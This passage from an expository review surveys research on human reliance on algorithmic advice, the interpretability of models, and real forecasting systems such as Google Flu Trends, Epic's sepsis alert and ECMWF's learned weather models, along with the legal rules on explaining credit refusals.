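so 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was almost exactly right. People who thought it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, and people who thought it was the average guess of earlier participants gave it 0.30. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds would move to about 156 in the first case and 154 in the second.

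The gap was similar for forecasts of songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and of how much one stranger would like another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the experiment about strangers, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice. In each experiment the "algorithm" was an average of other people's estimates, so Logg and colleagues could give identical advice under either label without lying. The experiments therefore measure the effect of the word "algorithm", not of any particular kind of model.

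Feedback about the algorithm's accuracy explains much of the disagreement with the earlier studies. Logg's participants did not learn how accurate the algorithm had been before they used its advice. As Logg and colleagues point out, Dietvorst's participants also chose the model more often than themselves when they had seen no results. In both sets of experiments, people were fairly willing to use an algorithm they knew little about. But only 32% chose the fixed model in the follow-up, where people had not seen it make errors and had only read its average error. Reading the average error may be enough to put people off, but the follow-up had no comparison group that wasn't told it.

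The measures also differ. A weight of 0.45 means that people moved less than halfway from their own guess towards the algorithm's advice. If they had to choose one forecast, many of them might well pick their own. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for an algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's. But attachment to one's own judgement is not the whole explanation. In one of Dietvorst's studies, seeing the model's results made people less likely to choose it even when the alternative was another participant.

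### The same model, shown and hidden

None of these participants saw an equation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing one helps. They asked 1,250 people online to price flats on New York's Upper West Side, most of them with help from a linear regression. Its simpler version was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

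A longer version added six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Four groups each saw either the two-input or the eight-input version, with its coefficients (the open model) or without them (the hidden model). A fifth group had no model. The researchers built the two versions to give the same forecasts, to the nearest $100,000, for all but one of the flats, so that differences in behaviour would come from the presentation.

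Participants first practised on ten flats with the true prices shown. For each new flat, they then guessed the model's forecast, saw it, and estimated the price themselves. The table shows the averages for ten ordinary flats, in thousands of dollars.

| | Open, 2 inputs | Open, 8 inputs | Hidden, 2 inputs | Hidden, 8 inputs | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's forecast | 132 | 261 | 206 | 239 | – |
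| Distance between own price and model's | 155 | 164 | 144 | 151 | – |
| Error in own price | 233 | 248 | 232 | 234 | 331 |

The open two-input model was clearly the easiest to predict. People who saw all eight coefficients made the largest errors of any group, so the advantage came from the model being both open and short.

People did not follow the model more closely when they could predict its output. The researchers' planned comparison of the open two-input model with the hidden eight-input one showed no significant difference. If anything, people's estimates were about $12,000 further from the forecasts of the open versions than from those of the hidden ones, although this difference was not statistically significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices divided by ten. The model's own forecasts missed the true prices of these flats by about $180,000 on average. People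 who had a model therefore got roughly 60% of the improvement they could have had by copying its forecasts.

The equation also has an obvious weak point, since it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. The researchers used this to test whether people would catch large errors. For an invented 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the equation gives about $1.5 million. The four groups' average prices ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, and people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated forecast than people who could not.

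The invented flat has no true price, but a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms sold for $649,000, and the two-input model priced it at $1.19 million. People without a model priced the real flat more accurately than people with one, and people with an open model did worse than those with a hidden one. The same participants trusted the model too little on ordinary flats and too much on an unusual one, so averaging how closely they followed it across all the flats would hide both mistakes.

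In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the open two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), but they followed both equally closely. When the experiment was repeated, the difference in reported confidence was no longer significant.

### Why openness did not help people catch errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected *information overload*, meaning that people busy with coefficients overlooked the flat's odd layout. They also suspected *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have already seen. People who could work out the model's forecast wrote down a figure near $1.5 million and could still see it when they set their own price. People with a hidden model tended to guess a lower forecast, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

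In one of two further experiments that tested these ideas, about 1,000 new participants priced all the flats themselves before they saw any model. Those shown an open model and those shown a hidden one then corrected the large errors about equally well. Thinking about each flat first may have made them notice the extra bathrooms, and they could now see their own first price instead of their guess at the model's. Another group saw the hidden model's forecasts labelled "Human Expert" and followed them as closely as people who saw the label "Model", so the experiment found neither algorithm aversion nor algorithm appreciation.

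The other experiment, with 800 people, left out the step of guessing the model's forecast. Half of the participants saw a red warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't see it, people with the open model again corrected the large errors less than people with the hidden one, so anchoring on their own guess at the forecast can't be the full explanation. The warning led people to depart further from the inflated forecasts, and with it the difference between open and hidden models was no longer significant.

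This is consistent with information overload but does not prove it, because nobody measured what participants looked at. Participants may also have found the high price more convincing when they could see the equation, since an extra $350,000 for each bathroom gave them a reason for it. Before the first experiment, the researchers had considered that people might follow a model more closely if they understood it. The last experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because a warning would help whether people had overlooked the bathrooms or had accepted them as a reason for the price.

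Both remedies, asking for the person's own estimate first and flagging unusual cases, would also work with a black box, since a separate program could check for unusual inputs. Being able to read the model helped the researchers more than the participants. The researchers could see from the coefficients that the number of bathrooms would cause errors, and they designed a flat to show it. Finding the same weakness in a black box would have taken much more testing. An auditor with time to study an equation may therefore benefit from seeing it, even if someone pricing one flat after another does not.

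### Professionals and real decisions

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, but some evidence comes from professionals. In Logg's last experiment, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2007 survey by Fildes and Goodwin of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight.

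Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe a study by Kaur and others in which data scientists also over-trusted and misused two interpretability tools: SHAP, which computes Shapley values, and a tool that fits models meant to be readable. The flat-pricing experiments tested only the display of a regression's own coefficients, so they do not show how people respond to explanations added afterwards, such as Shapley values.

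Low stakes may also have affected the results. The people pricing flats received a fixed fee of $1 to $2.50 regardless of accuracy, so they had little reason to study eight coefficients. Dietvorst's participants could earn more for accuracy, but at most $10. Participants also saw a few dozen forecasts at most. A loan officer who used the same model for a year might learn which applications it handles badly, especially if the bank reported which loans had failed. The main experiments also predate the wide use of chatbots, and people's expectations of algorithms may have changed since.

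None of these experiments compared a simple equation with a learned model of equal accuracy. The flat-pricing study used the same kind of linear regression for its hidden and open models, so its results concern how a model is shown, not how it was made. Dietvorst and colleagues thought that openness could make people more comfortable with a model or make it obvious that the model will err. A direct test would need a simple equation and a learned model that are equally accurate but fail on different cases. For example, a buyer can recognise the error when a regression overprices bathrooms, but a boosted-tree model with the same average error might misprice flats that look ordinary.

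## Records of forecasting systems in use

Hospitals, lenders and weather services each use a model for years, whereas people pricing flats in an experiment see only a few dozen forecasts. Over those years, the data the model receives can change, or its forecasts can start to influence the outcomes they predict.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure from surveillance reports, but about two weeks late, and Google hoped to get it sooner from people's searches. Its original equation was a regression with a single input:

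log-odds of a flu-related visit = a + b × log-odds of a flu-related search

Google Flu Trends used a very simple model form, but choosing its inputs was more complicated. A program compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC, and Google combined the 45 terms that matched best.

The 1,152 points were weekly flu figures from different regions over a few winters, so they were far from independent, and any search term that peaks every winter would match them well. If they had been independent, the best of 50 million unrelated terms would have reached a correlation of only about 0.16 by luck. The developers removed some seasonal terms by hand, such as searches about high school basketball. In 2009 the model completely missed a new strain of flu that spread outside the usual season, which suggests that it had partly been detecting winter. Google revised the model that year.

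The revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting from 21 August 2011. They exceeded the CDC's figures by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in the 2012–13 season they were more than double the CDC's figures. The table gives the average error over those two years, in percentage points of all doctor visits.

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
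| CDC figures from two weeks earlier, plus a seasonal pattern | 0.311 |
| Both together, corrected for Flu Trends' recent errors | 0.232 |

Old official flu data gave a 36% lower error than Google Flu Trends, which used current searches, and even three-week-old data did better. The searches were still useful, since adding them to the official data lowered the error by another quarter. Part of that gain was easy to get, because Flu Trends' error in one week predicted its error in the next.

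The overestimates most likely came from changes to Google's search engine. In June 2011 Google began suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could produce more flu searches from the same number of sick people. Alarming news coverage may have contributed, but it can't explain two years of overestimates. Outsiders could see the errors because the CDC kept publishing the true figures, but they couldn't test these explanations properly because Google never published the 45 search terms. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

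### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, so its form was specified and a person could have read its coefficients. But the model was proprietary, so outside researchers had to judge it by its results.

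Andrew Wong and others published the best-known test of Epic's sepsis prediction model in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). The model flagged patients who had not received timely antibiotics in only 183 of the sepsis cases (7%).

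Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how each side defined the outcome. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after that moment. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that antibiotics were also among the first version's inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model that uses the order can score well without giving the doctor new information. This resembles the leakage in the study that predicted high blood pressure from blood pressure drugs.

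Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the first version, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.70. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites individual AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

A specified form therefore offers no protection if nobody outside the company can see it. Publishing the coefficients would have helped, since a large one for antibiotics would have made readers suspicious. But it would not have revealed the problem with the billing codes, because the equation does not include the definition of the outcome.

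In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses gradient-boosted trees and can be retrained by each hospital system on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The second version triggered the alerts while the first ran silently. To compare false alarms, the researchers set each version's threshold so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

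| | Version 1 (logistic regression) | Version 2 (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better at every site, but this does not show that trees are better than regression. Epic had also addressed the earlier criticisms of its method, and each site had retrained the second version, while the first had fixed coefficients. These changes may explain much of the improvement, since reviews of clinical models found little average advantage for learned forms in well-matched comparisons.

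With the second version, staff would still have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch far more or far fewer cases than it intended. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour if there is no blood count yet. For this reason Wong and colleagues left out 10% to 30% of the patients with sepsis, so the AUCs exclude some of those who were ill soonest after arriving.

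The result still depends on the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham without showing the scores to clinicians. The model's AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions was used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which is often a sign that doctors suspect sepsis. The model may therefore have been relying partly on the doctors' suspicions.

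Dutta and colleagues note that Epic gives its customers full details of how it developed the second version. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study's outside validation of the first version, Epic told researchers that more than 100 organisations were still using that version and 95 were using the second.

### Learned models at the European weather centre

Weather services have long relied on mechanistic models, whose equations come from the physics of the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading mechanistic models. In February 2025 it put a neural network, AIFS, into regular use alongside that model. In July 2025 it added an ensemble version of AIFS, which produces about 50 different forecasts at a time to show the uncertainty.

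The learned models are now more accurate than the physical model on most measures. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the learned models' errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller. For rain and snow the gain is about 10%, which means the learned models can forecast half a day to a day further ahead with the same accuracy. ECMWF (2026) found that the learned ensemble typically makes 10–20% fewer large errors in winter temperatures outside the tropics.

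The physical model is still better at some things. AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but makes the storms too weak. At its launch, the learned ensemble also had larger errors than the physical one for wind speeds measured at weather stations, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

AIFS learned its form largely from the output of physical equations. Its main training data are a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model with observations. ECMWF trained the May 2026 version on reanalysis for 1979–2022, then on its own more recent estimates of the state of the atmosphere. Each forecast also starts from the physical system's estimate of current conditions. Comparing AIFS with the physical model therefore can't show how well a neural network would forecast without relying on physical equations.

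Because of this dependence, ECMWF upgraded its physical model and its learned ensemble on the same day in May 2026. The existing ensemble had made less accurate forecasts from the new starting data. Google's flu model had also received changed inputs, but ECMWF tested the effect of its change before it reached users. The dependence may weaken. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) announced real-time forecasts from a learned system that works directly from observations, without the physics-based estimate.

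### The AI Weather Quest

Physical equations have a clearer advantage a few weeks ahead. Since August 2025, ECMWF has run a live competition, the AI Weather Quest, for forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Every week, teams give the probability that temperature, air pressure and precipitation around the world will fall in each fifth of their usual range. The baseline is *climatology*, which gives each fifth a 20% chance.

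The score adds up the squared gaps between the cumulative probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better. If the outcome lands in the top fifth, climatology scores 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.2, and a forecast of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% scores 0.765, which is 36% better. If the outcome lands in the bottom fifth, that forecast scores 1.765, which is 47% worse than climatology. A team that leans the wrong way too often will therefore score worse than one that always submits climatology.

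Few models beat this baseline. Five did so at both lead times in autumn 2025, and seven in the following winter (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Weather Quest*). MicroDuet, which applies learned corrections to ECMWF's physical forecasts, led in both seasons and was significantly more accurate than the uncorrected forecasts for all three variables. The best purely learned model and the best hybrid improved significantly on the physical model mainly for precipitation.

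*Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), by MicroDuet's developers, reports that in a more demanding comparison, from autumn 2025, MicroDuet also beat six government agencies' physical models after they were corrected for their average errors, as well as a combination of those models. Its advantage therefore did not come only from removing a constant bias. Other teams led the spring webinar, for which ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists three different top scorers. After a year and more than 45 teams, ECMWF still identified correcting physical forecasts and combining several models as important sources of skill.

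### Record-breaking weather

A learned model might forecast ordinary days well but fail on weather unlike anything in its training data, when warnings matter most. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this on record-breaking heat, cold and wind from 2018 and 2020. They defined a heat record as a temperature above the highest for that place and calendar month in 1979–2017. Over all days, the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi were generally competitive with ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast, and often better. For the records, the physical forecast had smaller errors at almost every lead time.

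The learned models also underestimated heat records by more when the new record exceeded the old one by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues think the networks behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, whereas a regression tree has a hard cap and cannot predict beyond that value.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, dispute this interpretation. They argue that a network trained to minimise squared error, as GraphCast was, estimates the mean of the possible outcomes. Training on absolute error, as with Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, steers forecasts towards the median. Suppose temperatures of 34, 36, 38, 40 and 42 °C are equally likely and the old record is 39 °C. The mean and the median are both 38 °C, so the network forecasts no record. Its forecast is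 2 degrees too low when the temperature reaches 40 °C and 4 degrees too low when it reaches 42 °C. The underestimate grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though 38 °C is the forecast that minimises the expected error. A single run of a physical model can exceed the record because it simulates one possible course of the weather, not a mean or a median.

This explains the growing underestimate, but it may not explain the whole advantage of the physical forecast. For any given outcome, a forecast picked at random from the range of possibilities has a larger expected squared error than their mean. Zhang and colleagues also raised or lowered each model's forecasts by various amounts and checked how well they separated records from other days. The physical forecast still did better. However, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*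 (2026) scores single forecasts by the information they contain rather than by their values, and finds that learned models have greater potential accuracy on records.

Comparing ensembles avoids the problem, because both kinds of model then give probabilities. Wessel and colleagues compared two of Google's learned ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They measured the error in the probabilities with the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if a record occurred and 0 otherwise. They also tested the physical ensemble with a simple correction, in which the expected temperature is a linear function of the ensemble's mean plus a seasonal curve, and the variance is a linear function of the ensemble's variance.

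| Ensemble | Reduction in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | 39–45% |
| Physical, with the correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The last column covers lead times from 12 hours to five days. The correction needs only six parameters for each place and lead time, but it removed most of the complete misses. It did so partly by exaggerating the risk, as records occurred at only 72% of the rate the corrected forecasts implied. The learned ensembles were much closer to the observed frequency.

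The ranking also depends on which data the forecasts are scored against. ECMWF's operational estimates for 2022 contain 795,818 heat records and its reanalysis contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When scored against the reanalysis, the physical ensemble gave better probabilities of records three days ahead than the learned ensembles did. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Against these, the learned ensembles scored 7–10% better than the physical ensemble on records three days ahead and 16–19% better at three and a half days.

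The station results make it hard to argue that learned models are generally worse at forecasting record heat. However, the results cover only one variable in one year, and Wessel and colleagues do not rule out that learned models perform poorly on more extreme events. AIFS's underestimates of cyclone strength are a reason to keep running the physical model.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Average accuracy can earn trust in a weather service, but applicants who are refused a loan want to know why. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, US lenders must give applicants the specific reasons for a refusal or tell them they have a right to ask for those reasons. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, whatever kind of model it used.

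A traditional scorecard, like the one Hoadley built from a logistic regression, gives points for each characteristic and adds them up. If the pass mark is 150, an applicant who scores 115 fails.

| Characteristic | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Share of card limit in use | 25 | 45 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 35 | 40 |

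The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to compare an applicant's points with the average for people who just passed or the average for all applicants. This applicant lost most on card use (20 points) in the first comparison and on payment history (30 points) in the second. The main reason therefore depends on which average is used, even when the model is fully readable.

A learned model has no points to compare, so lenders need another method, such as Shapley values, to identify reasons for a refusal. Suppose a boosted-tree model predicts a 4% risk of default for someone with low card use and a long credit history, 6% if only one of these is unfavourable, and 20% if both are. The lender refuses anyone above 10%. With the first person as the reference, an applicant with high card use and a short history has 8 percentage points of extra risk attributed to each factor. The lender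 can give both as reasons, but the applicant cannot tell from them that fixing either one would be enough.

A lender that relied on conditional Shapley values could give applicants a reason that played no part in the decision, because the conditional version can credit an input the model never uses. That would fit poorly with the US rule. The marginal version avoids this error.

EU law puts more weight on explaining the procedure. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In a 2025 case about a customer refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract, the court added that handing over a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation. A company might instead say how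 far different personal data would have changed the result. For the applicant above, a lender could say that lower card use would have cut the risk from 20% to 6%, which it can calculate for either kind of model.

A newer consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives applicants a right to human intervention and a clear explanation when a lender assesses them automatically. The EU's AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Its duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

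### How the errors came to light

Flu Trends and AIFS both forecast quantities that are soon measured independently, so their forecasts could be compared continually with a baseline. Flu Trends used a simple equation, but these comparisons revealed its failings within two seasons. They have also helped AIFS gain acceptance, although nobody can interpret its weights. ECMWF reports the results every year to a committee of outside experts, whose latest assessment mentions the overly weak cyclones in AIFS forecasts as well as the gains.

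No outside body counts sepsis cases in each hospital every week, so the errors of the first version of Epic's sepsis model became widely known only when researchers with access to patient records looked for them. In lending, applicants can use the reasons given for a refusal to spot a wrong entry in their file, but only the lender has the repayment records needed to check whether the model predicts defaults well.

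Nobody assigned these models to hospitals, lenders or weather services at random. This has little effect on accuracy comparisons when two models forecast the same cases, as both versions of the sepsis model did, but it makes the models' effect on patients much harder to judge. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new alerts reduced deaths.

Alerts can also change the outcomes used to judge them. If an early alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the record shows a false alarm. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis, it may count as correct partly because of those orders. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Lenders have a different gap in their records because they never learn whether the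 people they refused would have repaid.

Failures are also more likely to become known in some fields than in others. The failure of Flu Trends became well known partly because the CDC published the figures it was trying to predict, while a lender whose model fails in the same way may replace it without telling anyone. Known failures therefore can't be used to estimate how often specified or learned models fail in practice.
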